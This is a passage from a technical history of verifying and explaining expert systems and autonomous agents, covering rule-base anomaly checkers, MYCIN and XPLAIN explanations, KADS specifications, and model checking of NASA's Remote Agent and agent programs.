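Q or R gives B      if there is a bomb threat or an intruder, lock down
A gives D           if evacuating, unlock the doors
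B gives not-D       if locking down, do not unlock the doors
```

If somebody reports a bomb threat, Q is true, so the program concludes both A and B. From A it concludes that it should unlock the doors, and from B that it should not. CHECK does not report this conflict because it looks for rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions, and these two rules have different conditions, A and B. Reporting every pair of rules with opposite conclusions would not help much, since many such pairs can never apply together.

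Rushby credits Ginsberg, and also Bellman and Walter, with recognising that an inconsistency may involve a large set of rules. Restated in ordinary logic, Bellman and Walter's method works like this:

1. Trace each of the incompatible conclusions back to the inputs that produce it. The program concludes D if P or Q is true, and not-D if Q or R is true.
2. Join the two conditions with "and", which gives (P or Q) and (Q or R).
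3. Look for inputs that make the joint condition true. If there are none, the contradiction can never arise.

Here the joint condition simplifies to "Q, or both P and R". The contradiction therefore occurs whenever there is a bomb threat, or a fire while an intruder is in the building. Five of the eight possible combinations of inputs lead to it.

A similar calculation finds missing cases. One takes the conditions for all the possible conclusions, joins them with "or", and checks whether the result is always true. In one of Bellman and Walter's examples, a program sets a variable to "high", "medium" or "false", depending on a whole number v and on whether a certain condition holds. Simplified, the rules are:

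| Value | If the condition holds | If it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| High | v greater than 10 | v greater than 20 |
| Medium | never | v from 7 to 20 |
| False | v at most 10 | v less than 6 |

The rules cover every number if the condition holds, but otherwise they skip 6. Bellman and Walter took several pages of algebra to find this gap. Rushby typed the combined formula into a theorem prover at SRI, which failed to prove that it was always true. When he changed "less than 6" to "at most 6", which is probably what the rules should have said, the prover succeeded in a couple of seconds.

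### The cost of following every chain

*Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) describes a program that applies this kind of analysis to a whole rule base. KB-Reducer, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, works out the smallest combinations of inputs that lead to each conclusion. In the building example, it would list "fire" and "bomb threat" under unlocking the doors, and "bomb threat" and "intruder" under not unlocking them. The contradiction shows up because "bomb threat" is in both lists. The lists also show which rules are redundant, including single rules that reach the same conclusion as a chain of others. If professors have doctorates and people with doctorates are graduates, a separate rule that professors are graduates adds nothing, but somebody who changes the other rules may have to change it too.

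Each input can be true, false or irrelevant to a conclusion, so in the worst case n inputs produce 3<sup>n</sup> combinations, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg accepted that any method guaranteed to find all such faults must sometimes take impossibly long. But he expected the worst case to be rare, because somebody would have to write rules distinguishing all those combinations. KB-Reducer checked a base of 570 rules in ten hours, generating 35,000 combinations.

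Williamson and Dahl (1993), in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, tried an extended version on six of Boeing's rule bases, with less encouraging results. It analysed one with 123 rules in just over five minutes, but one with 156 rules took about 120 hours, and on most of the rule bases it became very slow before it began looking for errors. The running time depended more on the connections between the rules than on their number. By stopping early, Williamson and Dahl could still analyse about two thirds of the rules in the difficult cases. Adding equations also made the results less reliable. No program can settle every question in logic with arithmetic, so this one used quick heuristics. It occasionally reported errors that did not exist, and it could miss real ones, so a clean result no longer guaranteed that the rules were consistent.

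Preece and his colleagues at Concordia University in Montréal developed a checker called COVER that made missing cases easier to find. ONCOCIN's table had a manageable eight combinations, but a table for 49 facts with three possible values each would need 3<sup>49</sup>, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. For a rule base of that size with 144 rules, COVER generated only 11,000 combinations. It combines facts only if existing rules connect them, and it checks the smallest combinations first. If no rule covers people who do not teach, it does not need to check people who do not teach and have no degree. However, COVER may miss a gap involving two facts that no existing rule connects.

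COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health services. Preece reports that the simplest checks, such as whether each conclusion is ever used, found the highest percentage of the faults. He also warns that not every anomaly was a fault, and that people usually had to investigate to find out. The number of warnings from a tool is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes a rule base contains. He thinks the main reason for the false alarms was that few real systems behaved purely as logic, and many depended on the order in which the inference engine carried out the rules.

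### Logic and the inference engine

Like the earlier rules about friendly aircraft, the four rules for the building are logically consistent, so a checker that tested only for that would pass them. Logic also doesn't predict what a system will do when its rules contradict each other. Any statement follows from contradictory premises, which is why *Verification and Validation of AI Software* (Riemenschneider, Linden and colleagues, 1992) calls a system with an inconsistent knowledge base generally useless. But most inference engines do not draw every conclusion that logic allows. An engine with the building's rules might unlock the doors and then lock them again, or do the reverse, depending on which rule it applied last. The result could be dangerous but would not be arbitrary, and predicting it requires knowing how the engine works.

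Engines also differ in how they handle missing information. Many treat a fact as false if they cannot deduce it. Such an engine applies the rule "if nobody has reported a threat, open the doors" when the user enters nothing, whereas another engine might wait for an answer. The same rules can therefore cover every case under one engine and leave gaps under another. Ginsberg's method took account of this assumption.

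An apparent fault can be a sensible design if the system tries its rules in a particular order. Two of ONCOCIN's rules gave different doses in the same situation, but one was a default that ONCOCIN tried only after the ordinary rules had failed, so the checker did not report them. Preece and colleagues thought a checker should warn about rules that serve as defaults for more specific ones, even when the programmer intended them that way, because somebody may later move the rules to an engine that picks them in a different order.

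Some faults appear only when one follows the program over time. Suppose one rule switches a lamp on when the room is dark, and another switches it off when the room is light. The rules never apply at the same moment, so they do not conflict, but at night the lamp will keep flashing on and off. Sinz (2001) tests for such loops by checking whether there is a situation in which the "on" rule would apply if the lamp were off and the "off" rule would apply if it were on, with everything else unchanged. If there is, the rules may loop, though whether they do can depend on the order in which the engine evaluates them.

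### Proving how the rules behave

By the early 1990s several groups were trying to prove what a rule-based program would do when it ran. At SRI, Waldinger and Stickel included the inference engine in the proof. Their axioms described the rules, how the rule language operates, and relevant facts about the subject. They gave the resulting conjectures to a theorem prover called SNARK.

SNARK supported induction, which is needed to prove that a program stops however much data it receives. In the grocery program, for example, each rule takes an item off the counter, so the program must stop after as many steps as there are items. Waldinger and Stickel could also handle rules that delete facts. Checkers such as KB-Reducer relied on the assumption that new information never removes an earlier conclusion, which made them unsuitable for many programs that keep a changing record of their work.

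A checker can look for contradictions without a specification, but to prove something about what a program does, somebody has to say what it should do. Waldinger and Stickel suggested working this out gradually, by trying to prove one conjecture after another. People could then use the resulting specification to rewrite the program with conventional methods. This resembles Bundy's proposal for reconstructing AI programs, in which an exploratory program also comes first and helps people discover what they should have specified.

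They applied the method only to simple systems, and Preece found the same limitation in most of the other attempts. Gamble, Roman and colleagues, in *Applying Formal Verification Methods to Pure Rule-Based Programs*, adapted a method for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, and a group at Honeywell adapted Dijkstra's method. The examples were small, such as noughts and crosses or the grocery program, but still took a great deal of effort. Preece knew of only one success on an industrial scale, at IBM, where engineers had adapted the company's "Cleanroom" software development method.

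Another approach is to restrict the rule language so that a program can always determine whether the rules are consistent and free of cycles. Dhungana, Tang and colleagues (2013) did this for DOPLER, a rule-based system that Siemens was using for configuration, the kind of task R1 had performed. The logic they defined was still expressive enough for practical use.

### Good tools or a bad notation?

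Rushby accepted that the checkers found a significant number of problems in typical rule bases, which supporters took as evidence that the tools worked. He suggested that it might only show how unreliable rule bases were, because if such crude tools found problems, many deeper ones probably remained. One checker had reported seven problems among the 110 rules of the satellite program, which also misdiagnosed some of its simulated failures.

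Preece's results give this view some support. A checker finds a mistake when two things the programmer wrote conflict. In many conventional languages, a programmer declares that a variable holds a number, so the compiler can report an error if a later line stores text in it. Most rule languages had few declarations, and almost any collection of correctly written rules was accepted as a rule base. If the simplest checks found the most faults, a stricter language would probably have caught many of those faults immediately. For example, a language that required programmers to declare every fact would reject the misspelling "profesor".

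But a better notation would not have prevented all the faults. ONCOCIN's specialist had overlooked some cases, and could have overlooked them just as easily when writing an ordinary program. The gap at 6 could also have occurred in an ordinary program, since programmers in every language confuse "less than" with "at most". The notation was poor, but the checkers were still useful for finding these mistakes.

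Neither the checks nor a stricter notation can show that the rules are true. Preece points out that anomaly checkers examine only the form of the rules, without independent information about the world. If every rule in ONCOCIN had prescribed twice the right dose, the tables could still have been complete and free of conflicts.

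## Did explanation require a different kind of program?

If a program gave its reasons, a doctor might notice a wrong dose that a rule-base checker had missed. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and other users to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. A later survey of 200 physicians supported this expectation. According to *Explanation as a Topic*, the physicians considered good explanations the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

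### What MYCIN could explain

A doctor could answer any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces an exchange in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times, and each answer moves one step closer to the diagnosis:

1. The answer helps to establish whether the patient is immunosuppressed.
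2. That helps to establish whether the patient has received steroids, since a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not.
3. That helps to identify the bacteria, since three kinds become more likely if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids.

MYCIN produced these answers by finding the rule that needed the fact and translating that rule into English. The answers were accurate because MYCIN was using those rules. But Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, dismissed the explanations of early expert systems as "just rule playbacks".

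Clancey discovered how little the playbacks conveyed when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One of the rules, slightly reworded, is:

```
If the infection is meningitis
and there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause
and the meningitis is bacterial
and the patient is over 17
and the patient is an alcoholic
then the cause may be diplococcus (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
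```

The numbers are the weights that MYCIN gave to the evidence. A student could memorise the rule without learning what alcohol has to do with meningitis, because MYCIN did not contain the explanation. Diplococcus normally lives in the mouth and throat. Alcoholics have weak defences, and they may breathe in fluid from the throat, which carries the organism to the lungs. From there it can reach the lining of the brain through the blood.

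The rule also leaves out the strategy behind it. In logic, conditions joined by "and" can come in any order, but MYCIN worked through them from top to bottom. It therefore established that the patient had meningitis before considering whether bacteria were the cause, and it checked the patient's age before asking about alcohol. Whoever wrote the rule had good reasons for this order, but MYCIN had no record of them. Elsewhere the order was arbitrary. When several rules could answer the same question, MYCIN tried them in the order they had been entered. A student watching the program could not tell which orderings were deliberate.

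Knowing the reason for a rule also helps a doctor decide when to break it. MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. If an infection threatens a child's life, a doctor who knows this may accept the damage to the teeth and prescribe the drug.

### What NEOMYCIN separated

Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. They kept the links between findings and diseases but put the strategy into separate instructions called meta-rules. One meta-rule, which follows the meta-rule for common causes, is to pursue the unusual causes of a disease. A separate classification of diseases records which causes are unusual. When NEOMYCIN considers bacterial meningitis, it looks up the unusual causes and investigates each in turn. The meta-rule does not mention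 meningitis, so it works for other diseases too, and a teacher can state it as a general principle. The reorganisation took many hours of discussion with MYCIN's original authors, because nobody had recorded the purpose of each condition in the rules.

The medical justifications were harder to build in. Clancey describes an experimental program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating them to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. But he doubted that a program should diagnose by following these steps. Doctors often cannot observe how an organism entered the body, and work it out only after making the diagnosis. The rules gave a quick answer, and the account of infection helped people understand and check it. On this view, a system that explains itself needs some knowledge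 it does not use to solve ordinary cases.

That knowledge becomes useful in unusual cases. Clancey mentions a fungal meningitis that unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught it in the San Joaquin Valley, so a rule might depend on whether they had travelled there. These patients had not travelled there; freak winds had carried the organism to them. A person who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of this, but a program with only the travel rule cannot.

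### Writing a program from its reasons

William Swartout studied the problem in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one, and some patients are especially sensitive to it. The original program explained itself by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disease, it reported that it had added myxedema to several lists and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was bookkeeping, and none of it explained why the patient needed less of the drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) compared the program to a recipe, which a cook can follow to bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

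Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a system that writes the advisor itself and keeps a record of its reasons. It starts with a model of the subject, which includes the facts that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis can all push the heart towards a dangerous rhythm. It also has general principles of treatment. One of them is to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangers. XPLAIN then works roughly as follows:

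1. It takes a goal, such as anticipating digitalis poisoning, and finds a principle for achieving it.
2. It searches the model for conditions that fit the principle, and finds low potassium and high calcium.
3. It writes a step for each, such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose".
4. It breaks each step into smaller ones until it reaches operations that the computer can carry out directly.

If a doctor asks why the advisor needs the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN uses its record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both make the dangerous rhythm more likely, so the advisor reduces the dose when potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter explanation and points out the similarity to potassium.

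NEOMYCIN reasons differently from MYCIN, but the advisor that XPLAIN generates can run much like the original advisor and differs mainly in how it was made. For Swartout, explanation required a different way of making programs and a record of the decisions, but not necessarily a different program.

The new method did expose a mistake in the old advisor, though. The principle about dangerous conditions applies only if the effect of the condition adds to that of the drug, and myxedema did not meet that requirement. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, but does not make patients more sensitive to it. The advisor should have accounted for myxedema when calculating how fast the patient excretes the drug. A rule-base checker would not have reported this mistake, because the way the old advisor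 handled myxedema did not conflict with any other part of the program.

XPLAIN had rebuilt major parts of the advisor but not all of it, and it could not answer every kind of question. When medical students and other trainees tried the old advisor in 1979, one did not know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. XPLAIN could not detect that sort of misunderstanding. Swartout also considered working backwards from a finished program to its principles. He expected this to be harder, because it would require the same medical knowledge and the program might fit more than one set of principles. People who try to explain trained neural networks have to work backwards in a similar way.

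### Two programs for one satellite

XPLAIN improved the explanations, but Swartout did not measure whether it improved the advice. A better test of performance comes from the satellite power system whose hand-written rule base had misdiagnosed some simulated failures. Pearce (1988), in *The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models*, describes a second program for the same job. It started from a qualitative model, which describes how the parts of the power system affect one another without exact numbers. A computer made each component of the model fail in turn and recorded the results. A learning algorithm then turned these examples into diagnostic rules. Rushby reports how the two programs compared:

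| | Written by hand | Derived from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems flagged by a checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated failures diagnosed | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Development time | Twice as long | Half as long |

The difference in diagnoses is probably not luck. If the second program had been no better than the first, it would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of getting all 14 right. But it might still be far from perfect, since a program that misses 15 per cent of failures has about a 10 per cent chance of passing 14 random tests. The checker's clean result is weaker evidence, because Pearce's method guarantees that the rules are consistent with the model.

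A single comparison is also weak evidence about other projects. Perhaps the first program was a poor example of a hand-written rule base. The satellite was a favourable subject, because engineers had designed its power system and knew how it worked. Even so, *Inducing Temporal Fault Diagnostic Rules from a Qualitative Model*, on later work with satellite power supplies, notes that many diagnostic problems involving time were beyond the learning algorithms in use. The comparison also measured only accuracy and effort, not whether engineers found the second program easier to understand.

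Rushby still thought the approach very promising. He compared rules to assembly language, in which programmers write a machine's individual instructions. Most programmers now use languages closer to their own way of thinking, and a compiler translates the result. Rushby expected AI programmers to move from rules to explicit models in the same way. In the satellite program, the model corresponded to source code and the 75 rules to compiled code, so people could concentrate on checking the model. Pearce likewise concluded that the main task in validation was making sure the model matched the real device.

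The analogy works less well for medicine. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. MYCIN's developers had not compiled its rules from a model that somebody could read. To get such a model, they would have had to do medical research.

### Specifying a diagnosis

In Europe, a group led by the University of Amsterdam made the separation of knowledge from strategy part of KADS, a general method it developed from the 1980s. Before programming, the developer describes the system in layers: facts about the subject, the basic inferences, and the task that puts the inferences in order. This resembles Marr's distinction between theory and algorithm, although the task layer already includes some of the procedure.

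Suppose a shed has a light and a heater that share a fuse. A simplified description in the style of KADS might be:

```
Domain:      the light works exactly when the fuse and bulb are sound
             the heater works exactly when the fuse and element are sound

Inferences:  propose:  suppose that one part is broken and no others
             predict:  use the domain facts to work out what would happen
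             compare:  keep the part if this matches what did happen

Task:        propose, predict and compare for each part,
             then report every part that was kept
```

Suppose the light is off but the heater works. A broken fuse would have stopped both, and a broken element would have stopped only the heater, so the program reports the bulb as the fault.

The test for a diagnosis is a form of Rushby and Whitehurst's model inversion. Stated in logic, the observations O must follow from the domain facts M together with the statement that part p is broken and all other parts are sound. One can prove that if the facts in M are true and exactly one part is broken, the report always includes that part. When the program proposes the broken part, its assumption is true, so its prediction matches the observations and it keeps the part. The proof does not depend on anything about fuses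 or heaters, so it also works for other machines if the domain facts determine what each fault would do.

The program can use the same description to explain that the bulb is probably broken because a broken fuse would have stopped the heater too. A reader can also see the main weakness, the assumption that only one part is broken. If the bulb and the heating element fail together, the program will wrongly identify the fuse as the fault. A rule such as "if neither works, replace the fuse" depends on the same assumption but does not include it.

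KADS descriptions originally relied on diagrams and ordinary prose, which people could interpret in different ways, so several groups developed formal languages for these or similar descriptions. (ML)², from Amsterdam, uses a suitable form of logic for each layer. KARL, from Karlsruhe, is executable, so developers can try a specification on examples before writing the final program. DESIRE, also from Amsterdam, describes a system as reasoning components that exchange information and specifies how their knowledge changes over time.

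In *Methodologies for the development of knowledge-based systems, 1982–2002*, Plant and Gamble set out three levels of quality. The highest requires a formal description like this one, and developers must also be able to trace the finished program back to the description or derive the program from it automatically by steps that preserve correctness. They place MYCIN at the lowest level. They do not expect every program to reach the highest, since a demonstration needs less rigour than a system on which lives depend.

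### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Edinburgh, wanted more than a readable description. In the early 1980s he argued that the knowledge a program uses should stay within a "human window", the range that people can follow. A program may fall outside this window by storing more answers than anyone could remember, or by calculating further ahead than anyone could follow.

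A chess program can play an ending perfectly from a table of positions and moves that contains no ideas a player could learn. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made such a table by calculating the best move for every position in which a king and queen play against a king and rook. Experts thought that the side with the queen should win without much trouble, and in the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could do so against Thompson's program within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He failed the first time, studied the ending, and won the second time on the fiftieth move.

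This hardly matters in a game, but Michie worried about places such as nuclear power stations, where operators need to know when to overrule a computer. He was willing to sacrifice some performance so that they could follow its reasoning. Programs that learn made the problem more pressing. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned accurate rules for chess endings, but chess experts could not understand them. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, partly solved this by having an expert divide the problem into smaller ones with meaningful names. The computer then learned a short set of rules for each. The results were much easier to follow, but an expert had to supply the structure.

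Michie's argument is strongest where a person has to take over from the computer or judge an answer that is hard to check. When a computer plans how to load an aircraft, a simple calculation shows whether the plan is safe, so people have less need to follow how the computer found it.

### When a good explanation is false

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since rejected this explanation, but it still helps people remember the rule. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer saw justifications as objective records of why a rule was correct. He wrote that people can come up with any number of reasons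 for or against a rule, and that it is more useful to record what was wrong with the previous version.

An explanation can be false about its subject or about the program that gives it. Swartout gives an example of the second kind. Programmers often write explanations in advance and store them as text. If somebody later changes the code but not the text, the program will give a reason unrelated to its answer. XPLAIN avoids this because the code and the explanation come from the same record. But if the medical model contains a mistake, XPLAIN can produce a wrong dose and a convincing justification for it.

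Swartout even saw a use for explanations that misdescribed the program. The old advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium fell below a certain level, while a newer version reduced it gradually. The old method is easier to understand, so Swartout suggested that the newer version might describe it first, as a "white lie", and correct it afterwards, as teachers often do. But a doctor who stopped after the first part would expect the wrong dose for a patient whose potassium was only slightly low.

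Michie's demand partly meets this objection, because he wanted people to understand the knowledge that the program actually uses, rather than a plausible story added afterwards. Somebody still has to check that the explanation matches what the program does. In the shed, the program diagnoses a faulty bulb and explains that the heater still works. One can test this explanation by changing only that observation, so that the heater is off as well. If the program still diagnoses a faulty bulb, the heater was not the reason.

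## What did formal methods find in planners and autonomous agents?

MYCIN and the digitalis advisor left the final decision to a doctor. A spacecraft often cannot wait for a person to decide, because a radio signal can take 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. In the 1990s NASA started building AI programs that would plan and act by themselves. Engineers could read the models, goals and plans written in these programs, but nobody could list every situation the programs might encounter. Some NASA researchers turned to model checking, which automatically searches every state of a finite model for violations of a given property.

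### Searching every state

According to *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004), researchers invented model checking in the 1980s to analyse communication protocols. It is especially good at finding faults in programs whose parts run at the same time. In a hypothetical example, two programs on a spacecraft share a camera and an antenna, and only one program can hold each device at a time. Program A takes the camera, then the antenna, sends a picture and releases both. Program B also needs both devices, but takes the antenna first.

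Starting with both devices free, a model checker follows every possible next step and records each new state until it finds no more:

| State | A holds | B holds | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | 2, 3 |
| 2 | camera | nothing | 4, 5 |
| 3 | nothing | antenna | 5, 6 |
| 4 | both | nothing | 1 |
| 5 | camera | antenna | none |
| 6 | nothing | both | 1 |

State 5 is a deadlock, because each program is waiting for the device that the other one holds. The checker also reports the path to it, in which A takes the camera and then B takes the antenna. A tester would see the deadlock only if B happened to act between A's two steps, which may be a few millionths of a second apart. If both programs take the camera first, the search finds five states and no deadlock.

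The number of states grows very quickly as programs are added. Each program here holds nothing, one device or both, so ten such programs have up to 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations, and forty have about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. People therefore usually check a simplified model, which may leave out the fault they are looking for. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, warns that a property may hold for four components and fail for five. He compares model checking to a form of testing with much wider coverage, and considers it better at proving systems wrong than at proving them right.

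### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 a program called the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, call this the first operational use of AI in space flight. The program had three main parts. The planner turned goals, such as photographing an asteroid, into a schedule of activities. The executive carried out the schedule by sending commands and running many tasks at once. The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to identify failures, and suggested repairs.

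Two years before the flight, NASA researchers had checked part of the executive with a model checker called SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and Penix later published this work in a journal as *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (2001). The executive used a table of locks to prevent conflicts between tasks. A task that needed the camera on would lock that property so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background program, the daemon, watched for changes and interrupted tasks if something they relied on stopped being true.

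The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model of the lock table, with only a few tasks and properties. They then specified two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property fails on the spacecraft, every task that relies on it eventually ends, either by itself or because the daemon stops it.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about a week, and a typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. The checking found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice.

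The programmers had protected tasks against interruption everywhere except in the code that released the locks. If the daemon interrupted a task there, the task ended without releasing its lock. All five errors were real errors in the LISP program. The developers said that testing would probably have missed them and that one was a major design flaw. Nobody had proved that the simplified model preserved every error, so there may have been others.

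### The same mistake in flight

One of the errors lay in the way the daemon went to sleep. Simplified, its instructions were:

```
repeat forever:
    check the lock table and repair any problem
    if nothing has changed in the meantime:
        sleep until something changes
```

If a property fails after the daemon finds that nothing has changed but before it goes to sleep, the signal that should wake it arrives while it is still awake and has no effect. The daemon then goes to sleep without responding to the failure. The researchers recommended putting the test and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

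The Remote Agent took over Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report. Another part of the executive contained the same mistake, this time in two tasks that exchanged signals:

1. Task A sees that B has sent no new signal and decides to sleep.
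2. Before A is asleep, B sends a signal.
3. A goes to sleep anyway.
4. B waits for A's reply, which A will send only after waking up.

The mistake had not shown up in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. SpaceDaily (1999) quotes team member Nicola Muscettola as saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it.

The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team found the cause by late afternoon. They wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it needed more testing and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again. On Friday the Remote Agent ran for another six hours without the fix and met all its remaining objectives.

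That weekend, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center tried to find the mistake independently. The Remote Agent team gave them the source code without saying where to look. Half the group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half modeled those lines in Java and used a new tool, Java PathFinder, to translate the model for SPIN. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock.

The test was not quite blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some members recognised the pattern from 1997 as they read the code, and SPIN confirmed their suspicion. The 1997 result is stronger evidence for model checking, since the researchers then had no failure to guide them. The programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check had ended, so the check did not prevent the deadlock. It was in any case a trial of the technology,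 and the group was not asked to cover the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so.

The mistake had little to do with AI, since any program with several tasks could contain it. Pecheur thinks that verifying autonomous software written with conventional techniques is much like verifying other software.

### Plans that came too late

The planner, which searched for a schedule that satisfied a large set of written constraints, was harder to check. In an experiment Pecheur describes, researchers hand-translated the constraints for a small robot, gave them to three model checkers, and found several flaws that testing had missed. The fastest checker, SMV, took 0.05 seconds, while the other two took about 30 seconds.

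Feather and Smith checked the plans instead of the planner. They loaded each plan into a database and turned the constraints into queries for violations, as Menzies and Pecheur explain. Rushby had suggested checking aircraft-loading plans in the same way.

Neither method addresses the problem that worried the Remote Agent team most in early 1999. The planner usually worked correctly but sometimes could not find a plan within the time limit, and on a moving spacecraft, as in missile defence, a late plan may be useless. The team redesigned the flight scenario to avoid the hardest cases. Tests then suggested that the planner would still fail for about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times, so the team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

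### Checking a diagnosis model

Livingstone was a better subject for model checking because its knowledge was already in a finite model. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model described the effects of each mode, such as no flow through a closed valve, and which commands changed the mode. *From Livingstone to SMV*, by Pecheur and Simmons, describes a program that translates such a model into SMV's language, along with the properties an engineer wants to check. The program also translates any violation back into Livingstone's terms. Engineers could therefore use SMV without learning its language or spending weeks on a separate model.

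SMV works with logical conditions that describe whole sets of states, rather than visiting each state individually. The condition "valve 1 is closed" covers every state in which that is true, whatever the other valves are doing. One Livingstone model, for a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere, had 10<sup>50</sup> states, and SMV could check it in less than a minute. This was partly because every state was within three steps of the start.

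Many of the checks looked for contradictions and gaps, as the rule-base checkers had done. In every mode, exactly one of the conditions for choosing the next mode must hold. An invented heater breaks this requirement:

```
when the heater is off:
    if the command is "on", switch to on
    if the battery is low, stay off
```

If the command is "on" and the battery is low, the model requires the heater to be both on and off. If neither condition holds, the model leaves the heater's state unspecified. The repair is to have the heater switch on if the command is "on" and the battery is not low, and stay off otherwise. Such checks found several minor errors in the Deep Space 1 model after engineers had tested it extensively.

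A consistent model can still be wrong about the spacecraft. If a real valve leaks when closed, SMV cannot detect the discrepancy, because it checks only the model. The translation also leaves out Livingstone's reasoning engine, which Pecheur and Simmons expect engineers to trust as programmers trust a compiler. Even with a correct model, the engine may miss a fault because its search is heuristic or because the sensors provide too little information.

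Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* describes later tools that deal with some of these problems. One looks for different faults that produce the same sensor readings. For example, when two fuses in a row protect one lamp, the lamp goes out whichever fuse blows. The tool runs two copies of the model on the same commands and searches for a run in which the readings agree but the faults differ. If it finds one, engineers can add a sensor before launch.

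Another tool, Livingstone PathFinder, runs the real reasoning engine with a simulated spacecraft, introduces faults and checks whether the engine diagnoses them. By default, the simulator and the engine use the same model, so a false statement about the valve would affect both and the test would not reveal it.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Java PathFinder was developed because translating the executive by hand in 1997 had been difficult. A later version checked Java programs directly, without translating them for SPIN, and it became useful for a different kind of AI software: agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher, Michael Wooldridge and others were studying how to verify agents written in languages with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, such as "an aircraft is approaching". A goal is something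 the agent has to bring about, and a plan gives the actions to take when the agent has certain beliefs and goals.

These researchers first translated agent programs for existing model checkers. Louise Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues later extended Java PathFinder so that it could check statements about an agent's beliefs and goals directly. Researchers at the University of Liverpool also tested a simple agent for flying an unmanned aircraft against a few of Britain's Rules of the Air. One such rule is that two aircraft approaching each other head-on should both turn right. Suppose an agent uses the first of these plans that applies:

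```
1. if you believe you have reached a waypoint, turn towards the next one
2. if you believe an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right
3. otherwise, fly straight on
```

The property to check is

□ (B approaching → ○ turn-right)

where □ means "always", B means "the agent believes" and ○ means "in the next step". The checker does not need to simulate the other aircraft. It allows any combination of beliefs at any time, which here means four cases:

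| Waypoint reached? | Aircraft approaching? | Next action | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Fly straight on | Holds |
| No | Yes | Turn right | Holds |
| Yes | No | Turn to next waypoint | Holds |
| Yes | Yes | Turn to next waypoint | Fails |

If the programmer swaps the first two plans, the property holds in all four cases. This agent's choice depends only on its current beliefs, so the property also holds for flights of any length. Practical agents' choices also depend on earlier events, so the checker has to follow sequences of beliefs too.

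The proof shows that the agent makes the right choice given its beliefs, not that the beliefs are true. If the radar misses an aircraft, the agent can fly into it without violating the property. McDermott's warning about names applies here too. The checker would give the same result if the belief were called G0034, since only the radar, and not the name, connects the belief with real aircraft.

Engineers need further premises to conclude anything about collisions, for example that the radar detects every aircraft within five kilometres and that this leaves enough time to turn. They have to support these premises with tests and physics. Where sensors are unreliable, they can use a model checker that calculates probabilities, as the Liverpool researchers did. If the radar misses one approaching aircraft in a hundred and the agent has no other source of information, the agent will fail to turn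 at least that often, however good its plans are.

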